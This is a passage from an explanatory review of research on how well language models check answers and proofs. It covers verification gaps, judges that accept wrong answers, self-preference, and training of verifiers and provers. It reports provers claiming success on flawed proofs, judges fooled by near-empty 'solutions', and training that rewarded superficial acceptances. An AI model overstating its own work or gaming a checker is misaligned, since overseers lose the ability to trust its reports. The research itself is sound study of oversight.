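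Real checkers also reject some correct steps. If a checker wrongly rejected 1% of them, a correct 100-step argument would pass only 37% of the time. A stricter checker may therefore miss fewer errors but be less useful, which is roughly what happened with the strict step-by-step prompt that Naik and colleagues tried.

The calculation treats all steps alike, so it underestimates how well experts check a proof when they concentrate on the hardest step, as the *First Proof* referees did. It may overestimate how well other readers check, since errors that look like routine steps are harder to notice than the average error.

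### Generating errors and classifying them

The arguments so far apply to any solver and any checker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about language models in particular, relating how often a model generates errors to how well its own probabilities separate valid statements from errors. The theorem was published again in *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

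The theorem assumes a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The training data contain only valid texts. Imagine a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. A simple rule classifies each item by the probability that the model would generate it. If this exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the rule labels the item valid, and otherwise it labels it an error. Then

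err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test items that the rule misclassifies. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to all texts above the threshold. When the model answers questions instead of generating text freely, |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and the threshold becomes one divided by that smallest number.

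The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the rule mistakes some errors for valid texts. Each of these errors makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Below the threshold, the rule mislabels valid texts as errors. A calibrated model generates texts from this region about as often as they occur in the training distribution. It generates each valid text there with probability at most 1/|E|, so all of them together account for at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the region's probability falls on errors.

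For example, suppose a model must name the birthday of someone who never appeared in its training data, and can answer only with a date. It spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every date an error. Its only mistake is the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

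The bound is most informative for models that have only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because whenever δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions. Later training can make δ large, and the bound may then give very little information. For instance, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated if its training data usually gave an answer. The bound is also uninformative for true-or-false questions, where |V|/|E| is 1, and Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple choice.

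The theorem also works in only one direction. If a calibrated model rarely generates errors, and possible errors far outnumber valid answers, its probabilities must separate the two well. Good separation does not guarantee few errors, though. Suppose a model puts half its probability on the right birthday and spreads the other half evenly over the 364 wrong dates. The rule classifies every date correctly, yet the model answers wrongly half the time. (This model is poorly calibrated, with a δ of 1/2.)

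The rule classifies "March 7" using the probability that the model would write it after the question "When is her birthday?" When someone asks the model to check that answer, its verdict depends instead on the probability that it writes "Correct" after a prompt containing both the question and "March 7". The theorem does not relate these two probabilities, so it does not show that a model that makes many errors must be bad at checking answers.

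Factoring shows how much easier it can be to check an answer than to find one. If a model has to name a prime factor of a 600-digit number, it will usually give the right factor no more probability than a vast number of wrong ones, so its probabilities cannot be used to identify it. But if the model is given a proposed factor, it can use a program to do the division and then correctly say whether the number is a factor. Models can also be worse at checking than at generating. Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact in training and found that models stopped generating the old answer but still confirmed it when asked.

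Some hard problems also have answers that are hard to check. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decryption. If a cipher is secure, no person or model without the secret key can efficiently work out the hidden message, or even tell the right message from a random one.

### An easy check that most models failed

Complexity theory describes what some program could do, but a language model may not have learned to do it. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. That work suggests that a shallow transformer can often carry out a check, while planning a long solution takes more computation. Easy checking is therefore possible in principle, but a model still has to learn it in training.

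Song and colleagues tested this with 288 Sudoku puzzles on 4 × 4 grids, each with one solution. The models reasoned in writing both when they solved the puzzles and when they judged their own solutions. The results for the Qwen-2 family were:

| Model size (parameters) | Solve rate | Filtering gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.66% | −0.09 points |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62% | 0.04 points |
| 7 billion | 2.09% | −0.07 points |
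| 72 billion | 8.82% | 16.99 points |

Checking nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy, from 8.8% to 25.8%, but did not help the three smaller models. Even for the largest model, about three-quarters of the solutions that remained after filtering were wrong. Across the model families, only the largest models, including Qwen-1.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, improved noticeably.

Most of the models did gain from checking their own answers to school arithmetic, even though checking has much less theoretical advantage there than in Sudoku. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen many examples of people checking mathematics during training, but few of people checking Sudoku. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

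Errors at individual steps may also contribute. A 4 × 4 grid has 12 rows, columns and boxes to inspect. A model that gets each inspection right 95% of the time will get all 12 right only 54% of the time. A short program can easily do all 12 without error.

The test is limited as evidence about complexity. Theoretical results about Sudoku concern how the work grows as the grid gets larger, but a 4 × 4 grid has only 288 legal completions, so a program could find the answer by trying them all. The models are also old. They had not been trained to follow instructions and could write at most 512 tokens per response, which leaves little room to work through a puzzle. Current models may well check such grids reliably. But the result shows that a model can fail at a check that is trivial for a computer, even when it is given every number it needs.

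### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

Checking a Sudoku solution takes work but no outside knowledge, while checking a claim about a stranger's birthday requires information that reasoning can't supply. Davidson and colleagues divide generation-verification gaps into three classes according to what a checker needs.

A *factual* gap is the difference between a model's ability to recall a fact and its ability to recognize one. A model chooses between two answers when asked whether a fact is true, but has to produce the right words when asked to supply it. Researchers can score both abilities objectively and trace them to particular training texts.

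Song and colleagues found almost no gain from filtering on factual questions. The Qwen-2 models correctly answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of 3,610 trivia questions, and filtering changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. They argue that a model has either learned a fact or not, so checking its own answers adds nothing. The factual gap that Davidson and colleagues describe could still exist, because a model may recognize a right answer supplied by someone else even if it gains nothing from filtering its own.

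A *computational* gap is the kind complexity theory describes, as in Sudoku or factoring. Davidson and colleagues write that for many such problems solving is "provably harder" than checking, though for problems in NP this holds only if P ≠ NP. Answers to these problems are as easy to score as factual answers. But a model's reasoning skill seems to come from a large, scattered set of training examples, so researchers cannot easily trace it to particular texts.

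An *aesthetic* gap is the difference between appreciating good work and producing it. Many people can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to write like him, or even to explain what makes it good. Models can also prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* argues that the gap is especially wide in creative work because it has to be both good and new. But nobody can judge creative work as objectively as they can check a sum, so it is harder to show that a judgment is right.

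A single technical answer can combine facts, calculations and judgment. In a footbridge design, the strength of the steel is a fact, the forces in the bars are calculated, and whether the layout is sensible is partly a matter of judgment. A verifier might recompute every force correctly and still approve an unsafe bridge because it accepted the wrong value for the steel's strength.

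## Why language models misjudge proposed answers

When a language model judges a proposed answer, it often attempts the problem itself in its written reasoning, then compares its result with the proposed answer before giving a verdict. Two cases from Zhou and colleagues show how this can fail in opposite directions.

In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, in the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball from his bag to hers. What is the chance that the two bags end up with the same contents? Bob has six balls to choose from and two of them are the color Alice gave him, so the chance is 2/6, or 1/3. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, got this right. GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, also counted six possible outcomes and two favorable ones, but then gave the answer as 1/5 and rejected the solution.

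In another problem, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the chance that their sum is even. The correct answer is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B concluded that the sum is always even, although it had written earlier that 2 plus an odd prime is odd. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, identified the contradiction and worked out 13/18 itself. The same verifier also judged GPT-4o's solution, which overlooked the case where both people pick 2 but was consistent from there to its answer of 25/36. The verifier repeated GPT-4o's mistaken claim and accepted the solution without working out its own answer.

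A verifier can therefore reject a correct answer because its own answer is wrong, and it can accept a wrong answer to a problem it can solve.

### Solving the problem again

Language models are more likely to reject correct answers when problems are harder. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers to 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. They ranked the problems from easiest to hardest by how often the models solved them. The models accepted a larger share of correct answers on easier problems, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty.

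To find out why, the researchers gave another model the correct answers and had it check GPT-4o's verdicts for solving mistakes. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. The rest, more than half, had other causes.

A verifier could just solve the problem again and accept the candidate answer if the two answers match. Its true positive rate is the chance that it gets the right answer when the candidate is right. Its false positive rate is the chance that it makes the same mistake when the candidate is wrong. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving any problem, and its wrong answers almost never match each other. If it checks its own answers this way, it accepts 60% of the correct ones and almost none of the wrong ones, so nearly everything it accepts is right.

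Now suppose the model always solves six problems in ten and, on each of the other four, gives the same wrong answer every time. Its solve rate is still 60%, but solving a problem again always produces the same answer, so the model accepts all its own answers and the check is useless. Solving a problem again can catch only random slips, because a consistent misunderstanding leads to the same mistake each time.

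On multiple-choice questions, re-solving can be worse than guessing. If a verifier always gets a three-option question wrong, it rejects every correct candidate. It also accepts about half of the wrong candidates, because there are only two wrong options and the candidate often matches the verifier's own answer. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why verifiers scored below 50% on the hardest reasoning questions.

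A model's ability to solve problems only partly explains how well it verifies answers. On problems of medium difficulty, the models that solved more also judged better, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, even for better solvers. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about ten percentage points. A model that can produce the right answer evidently does not always use it when judging someone else's solution, as the prime-number case shows.

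False acceptances depend much more on which model wrote the candidate solution. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Problem difficulty probably does not explain the difference, because the comparison used only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake. The researchers searched 98,782 wrong solutions for self-contradictions, basic mathematical slips and missing final answers. Stronger models made fewer of these errors, which are the easiest to notice. The remaining mistakes tend to be missed cases or bad assumptions in otherwise orderly arguments.

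Faulty answer keys may also contribute. If the key is wrong and a strong model answers correctly, the answer counts as an error that the verifier failed to catch. This would affect strong models most, because they make fewer real errors. Faulty keys are unlikely to account for most of a 51-point difference, though.

Checking therefore helps weaker models more. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' candidate answers, the difference fell to 2.5 points.

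### Errors that solver and verifier share

Whatever led a model to a wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer when it checks its own work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 models on nine benchmarks. Models gained least from checking their own solutions, somewhat more from checking those of models in the same family, and most from checking those of other families. The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong solutions from itself or from models in its family.

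Part of this pattern would appear even if models did not favor their own work. Filtering gain shrinks when nearly all candidates are correct, and a strong model judging its own answers has few errors to remove. Those errors are also the subtle kind that Zhou and colleagues found hardest to detect. The models it judges from other families are often weaker, so they make more mistakes and more obvious ones.

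Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting each one into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, and when the two models came from different families, the gain from checking fell as similarity rose. This is better evidence that resemblance affects verification, but strong models may produce similar solutions simply because they are strong.

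*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment. Six small models that can read images answered questions about medical scans, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. The researchers adjusted for some verifiers accepting more answers overall and some models' errors being easier to accept. For all six verifiers, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still higher when the verifier had written it, by a factor of between 2.32 and 8.53. If a verifier accepts another model's errors half the time, these ratios imply that it would accept its own about 70% to 90% of the time.

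This could mean that models favor answers that sound like their own, or that they make the same mistake twice. To separate these explanations, Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again. In 79.0% of cases it gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one. A preference for familiar wording can't explain this, because the model couldn't see the earlier answer. The figure may overstate how specific the shared mistakes are, since two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. Still, repetition of the original error seems to explain most of the apparent favoritism in these models.

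Repeated checking also removes few of these errors. When the models revised their answers over five rounds using their own feedback, only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers ended up corrected, depending on the dataset. Between 66.9% and 96.0% ended up both wrong and approved.

Using a different company's model to judge answers may help less than one would hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked judges which of two responses was better. Errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, was only 0.07.

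In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges all got 51 of 1,000 items wrong, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between their errors, written ρ, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

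Evidence on whether different models make the same errors as judges is mixed. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on checking whether long research reports and programming work met stated requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% for research and 20.6% for programming. Low overlap doesn't show that the errors are independent, however. If two judges each erred independently at random on 10% of items, both would be wrong on only about 5% of the items that at least one got wrong.

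These three studies compare judges with each other, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether a judge shares the solver's errors. But the same models serve as both solvers and judges. If leading models misjudge many of the same items, one may well miss another's mistake.

### Accepting too much or too little

Shared errors can't explain every false acceptance, because some verifiers approve answers they would never have written. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects results from studies of verifiers, including some in which the "solution" began with a stock phrase or was little more than a single symbol. Such tricks raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, but only to 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for the reasoning model o1. The weaker verifiers evidently responded to signs that a solution was present without checking its content.

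Language models usually err toward accepting proposed answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports a model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to competition mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The small medical models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers on average. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, found the same tendency across several benchmarks and model families. It uses the term *epistemic bias* for models' tendency to accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject incorrect ones.

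The workshop paper also found that models were often less accurate at judging answers than at solving the same tasks, including multiple-choice questions and programming, even though a random guess is usually more likely to be right when judging. The paper links this shortfall to *perturbation insensitivity*, a failure to notice one small error in an otherwise correct solution.

Some local errors are easier to notice than others. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gave language models worked solutions and asked whether the answer followed. The solutions were intact, were missing a required calculation, or contained an invented supporting fact. The models accepted 78% to 99% of the solutions that were missing a calculation. The largest model, with 26 billion parameters, objected to 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact but only 4.7% of those missing a calculation. It also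 objected to 2.0% of the intact solutions, so it could barely distinguish them from the ones missing a calculation.

A missing step is harder for a judge to notice than an invented fact, because the judge must work out what should have been there. Accepting an answer with a missing step is not always a serious error, since people often leave out steps and a skipped calculation can still have a correct result. It matters most when the missing step is the hardest one, and the referees of *First Proof* often found AI-written proofs too brief at that point.

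Models can also reject many correct answers. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents, rather than judging it directly. Every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, they accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and 3.7% to 20.8% of invalid ones. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted none of the solutions designed to fool them, but only 23.0% of the valid ones.

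The two formats probably encourage opposite mistakes. Someone who writes a checking program must anticipate every acceptable form of the answer, and the program rejects any form they forgot. A model that reads a finished solution can accept a wrong answer because the argument for it is persuasive. The same judge can also make both mistakes. The study of research and programming requirements found that judges sometimes treated partial evidence as enough and sometimes added requirements of their own, such as particular wording. An overall bias toward acceptance therefore depends on the particular model, prompt and task.

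### Missing information

Verifiers miss some errors because they lack the information needed to detect them. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) give an example in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

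On a benchmark of claims that must agree with a source text, showing the source to three language model judges raised their balanced accuracy from 56.5–58.7% to 77.5–79.5%. The cheapest judge with the source did better than the best judge without it, even though the judges differed in price by a factor of at least ten.

Models can also misjudge an answer because they lack the information needed to check it. For example, a model that judges a bridge calculation without seeing the design code can't determine whether the engineer used the required safety factor. This differs from the failures above, such as the problem about colored balls, where GPT-4o had all the information it needed.

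### Earlier experiments, and what has changed

Many of the best-known claims that models can't judge their own work come from experiments on models now several generations old. West and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and compared them with people on 13 language datasets. The models and the people wrote answers, which human raters marked, and also picked the correct answer from a list. On ten datasets, at least one model was better than people at writing answers but worse at picking them, and on seven this was true of both models.

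GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article 100% of the time when the wrong summaries were on unrelated topics, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases. GPT-4 also made mistakes about its own text. After writing a story in which friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, it answered that the story mentioned only one design.

These results compare GPT-4 with people, so they do not show whether GPT-4 judged worse than it wrote. Davidson and colleagues add that the tasks differed in kind from recalling and recognizing facts, so the two sets of results may have different explanations.

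Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-[In]Correct*, had 14 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4-turbo, write several answers to each question and then choose the best. The tasks covered arithmetic, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. If a model could judge its own answers, its choice should have beaten a random pick. The improvement was statistically significant in only two cases, both on trivia. Some models did much worse than random. Llama 2 7B scored 20.2% on trivia, compared with 37.1% for a random pick.

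The design left little room for improvement in the strongest models. GPT-4-turbo already solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems, and its choices raised this to 94.3%. A small gain that is not statistically significant is also only weak evidence of no gain. Stronger models mostly had small positive differences, which suggests that judging improved with ability.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the cause was that most language models learn by predicting the next word. Two models that had learned partly by filling in missing passages gained 4.2 to 6.0 points on trivia and truthfulness from choosing among their own answers, but 1.3 points or less on arithmetic. The two models also had different training data, so the experiment can't establish that the learning method was responsible. Ordinary models also judged answers better when the wrong options were easier to reject, which suggests that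 the fault was not inherent in next-word prediction.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) reported the most negative results, in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*. They had a June 2023 version of GPT-4 try to solve a problem, criticize its solution and try again, for up to 15 rounds. In the Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers to make 24. Graph coloring required coloring a network so that no two connected points had the same color. Blocksworld required a plan for stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld was the same puzzle with its terms changed to disguise it. A simple program can check answers to all four kinds of problem exactly.

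| Task | Solved at first attempt | Solved with self-critique | Solved with an exact checker | Correct candidates accepted by GPT-4 | Wrong candidates accepted by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 79.3% | 10.4% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 84.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 2.9% | 0.5% |

In graph coloring, GPT-4 was slightly more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one, even though checking only requires looking at each connection in turn. It rejected nearly every correct solution and replaced many of them with worse ones. Stechly and colleagues argue that the theoretical ease of checking is irrelevant if a model mostly retrieves patterns similar to its training text. This explanation fits Blocksworld less well, since self-critique helped there. Perhaps the familiar wording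 made the checks easier to retrieve, in which case retrieval is sometimes good enough to be useful.

In the Game of 24, self-critique made GPT-4's results slightly worse, although a verifier with the error rates in the last two columns should have improved them. Those rates come from a separate set of proposed solutions. Either GPT-4 judged its own attempts less accurately than that set, or its criticisms misled the next attempt. The criticisms were full of invented mistakes, which is some evidence for the second explanation. GPT-4 sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

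Newer reasoning models write long workings before they answer, which has changed what these experiments measure. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for signs of self-checking, such as the phrases "wait" and "let me check". These appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The models that already checked themselves while solving gained very little from a separate check afterwards.

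Reasoning models may therefore gain little from self-verification because they have already corrected the mistakes they can recognize, whereas in 2023 a low gain could mean that a model failed to recognize its mistakes. The explanation for reasoning models is plausible but unproven. Searching for phrases doesn't measure whether the checks worked, and the models that checked most were also the best solvers, so they had fewer errors left to remove.

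Longer reasoning has not removed the underlying difficulties. Zhou and colleagues repeated their tests with two Qwen3 models in reasoning mode. Unlike the ordinary models, these detected errors better as problems got easier. But they still rejected correct answers more often on harder problems and missed errors more often in stronger models' answers.

### When judging goes better than solving

Models gain most from checking answers when checking is easier than solving and they know how to check. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains on school arithmetic, competition mathematics, Sudoku and the logic puzzle 3SAT. They found smaller gains on common sense, social science and specialist science questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

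Matrix multiplication also belonged to the low-gain group. There is a shortcut for checking a product, although Lu and colleagues write that there is none. To check whether A × B = C, one can multiply a random list of numbers by B and then by A, multiply the same list by C, and compare the results. This takes far less work than computing the product, and a wrong answer is unlikely to pass several such tests. A model that recalculates the whole product does not benefit from the shortcut.

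A model can also seem better at judging answers than at producing them because stronger models wrote the candidates. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), several models chose among candidate answers to questions about videos. Phi-3.5, a weak model, answered 32.5% of the questions correctly by itself, but chose a correct answer 51.8% of the time when given candidates from stronger models. Always choosing the most common candidate would have scored 58.9%.

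Phi-3.5 therefore benefited partly from other models' ability. Of the five verifiers that judged this pool, only GPT-5.6 Sol, with 62.0%, did better than picking the most common answer. It was also the best solver of the five, so it had the smallest difference between its choosing and solving scores. A model can thus score much higher at choosing than at solving because it is a weak solver, not because it is a good judge.

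A model that judges its own answers can't draw on another model's ability, so it needs a check that won't simply repeat its mistakes. Asking a narrower question can help. In a medical test by Jin and colleagues, when a new attempt at a question produced a different answer, the model identified the smallest visible difference between what the two answers implied. It then examined the image for that feature alone, without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had previously accepted, but it also rejected 12.1% of the right ones. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* similarly found that explicit criteria improved judging.

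## How training changes the two abilities

Narrower questions and explicit criteria help a model use the judgment it already has. Training can improve that judgment, but the usual training in mathematics and programming rewards models only for their solutions.

### What a reward for correct answers teaches

The usual method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), requires many problems with trusted answers. In the version that Chen and colleagues used, each problem goes through four steps:

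1. The model writes eight candidate solutions.
2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.
3. The training software calculates each candidate's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The software adjusts the model so that every token in a candidate with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in a candidate with a negative advantage becomes less likely. A limit on each adjustment keeps the training stable.

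Suppose two of the eight candidates are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct candidate has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Every token in a candidate solution shares the same advantage, so if a solution contains two errors that cancel out, training makes both more likely. It also reinforces a careless check that happens to approve a right answer. The program never prompts the model to judge whether a solution is correct, so it never rewards a correct verdict.

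A model could still learn to check its work under this reward, since catching a mistake partway through can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Models trained with RLVR write sentences that look like checks, but Chen and colleagues cite later analyses that found most of these checks had little effect on the final answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws.

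### Training a model only to judge

The same four steps can train a judge. The model receives a problem and a candidate solution, writes its reasoning and gives a verdict, and the program rewards a verdict that matches the answer key. Chen and colleagues compared training to solve with training to judge on three sizes of Qwen2.5, using about 17,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 training steps for each. The judging version used the model's own latest solutions, half of them correct and half wrong, and gave no reward for solving problems.

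They then tested solving on six mathematics benchmarks and judging on solutions that another model had written:

| Model size (parameters) | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
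| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

After training only on judging answers, models solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. They also wrote shorter solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model used an average of 1,152 tokens after being trained to judge and 4,458 after being trained to solve.

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge improves solving, while learning to solve does not bring a matching improvement in judging. The second conclusion depends heavily on the smaller models. In the largest model, solving training raised judging accuracy by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from judging training. The smallest model is a weak test because solving training barely improved its solving. Its majority-vote accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose only from 52.2% to 54.2%. The judging scores are also raw accuracies, so a model could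 have gained some points just by accepting or rejecting answers more often.

Models often judge a solution by working out the problem again, so rewarding correct verdicts partly rewards correct solving. This may be why practice at judging improves solving. Chen and colleagues propose instead that the model learns to notice its own mistakes as it works. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert errors into the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems and asked models to continue from there. The model trained to judge recovered much more often than the one trained to solve. This supports their explanation, although a better solver might also recover more often.

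Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best. It raised average solving accuracy by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points for the smallest, middle and largest models, compared with training on solving alone. The experiments cover only mathematics and small models, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for larger models or other subjects.

Some support comes from programming. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write solutions and to compare pairs of its own solutions. Its first-attempt accuracy on programming problems was up to 8.7% higher than after standard training in writing solutions.

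### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Rewarding correct verdicts also has a weakness, because a model that guesses will be right about half the time. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *ProofVerifier* when they trained models to judge whole proofs. Early in training, the models tended to accept proofs, and their acceptances were much shorter than their rejections, which had to locate an error. A standard version of the training procedure gives every response the same total weight, so each token in a short response counts for more. The procedure therefore strongly reinforced brief, superficial acceptances whenever the proof was correct.

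Garbled or repetitive reasoning also received the full reward if it ended in the right verdict. Training runs that collapsed often deteriorated severely within 5 to 10 steps of the first such text. Yang and colleagues changed the weighting and used another model to withhold the reward for incoherent reasoning. Their largest verifier's accuracy on 238 human-marked proofs then rose from 72.5% to 82.4%. Accepting every proof would have been 59% accurate.

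A fluent analysis can still report a fault that does not exist. Shao and colleagues addressed this problem when they trained DeepSeekMath-V2 to write and judge proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for fatal ones. The verifier was then trained to analyze a proof and predict its score, with a reward that fell as the prediction moved away from the expert's score. But the verifier could receive the full reward for giving a bad proof a 0 even if its analysis described faults that did not exist.

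Experts therefore also graded some of the analyses, and the team used those grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which judges whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. When Shao and colleagues multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also produced these quality grades, so part of the increase may reflect biases in its grading.

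### Training a prover and its judge together

The verifier then served as the source of rewards for a model that writes proofs. At first, when this model had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed its reward to

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high when the score the model gives its own proof matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier rates the model's analysis as sound. A model earns 0 if it writes a fatally flawed proof and rates it perfect, but up to 0.24 if it describes the flaw accurately. It earns up to 1 if it writes a complete proof and rates it as complete. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing the flaws in its proof before it finishes.

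As the prover improved, it made errors that the verifier often missed, so the verifier needed new training examples. Expert labels would have been slow to collect, so the team had the verifier analyze each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier check every fault it reported. A proof received a low score if enough analyses found confirmed faults, and a 1 if none did. Unclear cases went to experts or were left out. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling entirely, and in spot checks its scores agreed well with expert opinion.

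Analyzing a proof repeatedly can reveal errors that a single analysis would usually miss. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding an error, 64 analyses will all miss it only about once in 850 cases. But if the verifier shares the misconception behind the error, extra analyses won't help, and the flawed proof will enter the training data labeled as correct.

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote many proofs, judged each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Human experts assessed the results and found that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified real faults in its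 own work. This is strong evidence that a trained model can judge its own proofs usefully, at least in competition mathematics. How much the self-assessment reward contributed is unclear, because the system also used a lot of computation.

Researchers at NVIDIA have since built on the method. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applied the same cycle of writing, judging and revising to a 30-billion-parameter model. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a 550-billion-parameter model. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. It combined the original model with two retrained versions. One was trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded its proofs but left out the self-assessment reward. The other was trained to imitate 414,890 examples from another model, more than half of them judgments of proofs.

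Moshkov and colleagues also tested all three as verifiers on the same 300 proofs. Each version judged every proof eight times and accepted it only if all eight judgments gave it full marks. The last column is the difference between the two acceptance rates, Youden's J:

| Version | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.2% | 31.6% | 0.46 |
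| Trained by reinforcement to write proofs | 35.8% | 12.4% | 0.23 |
| Trained on examples of proofs and judgments | 30.9% | 4.5% | 0.26 |

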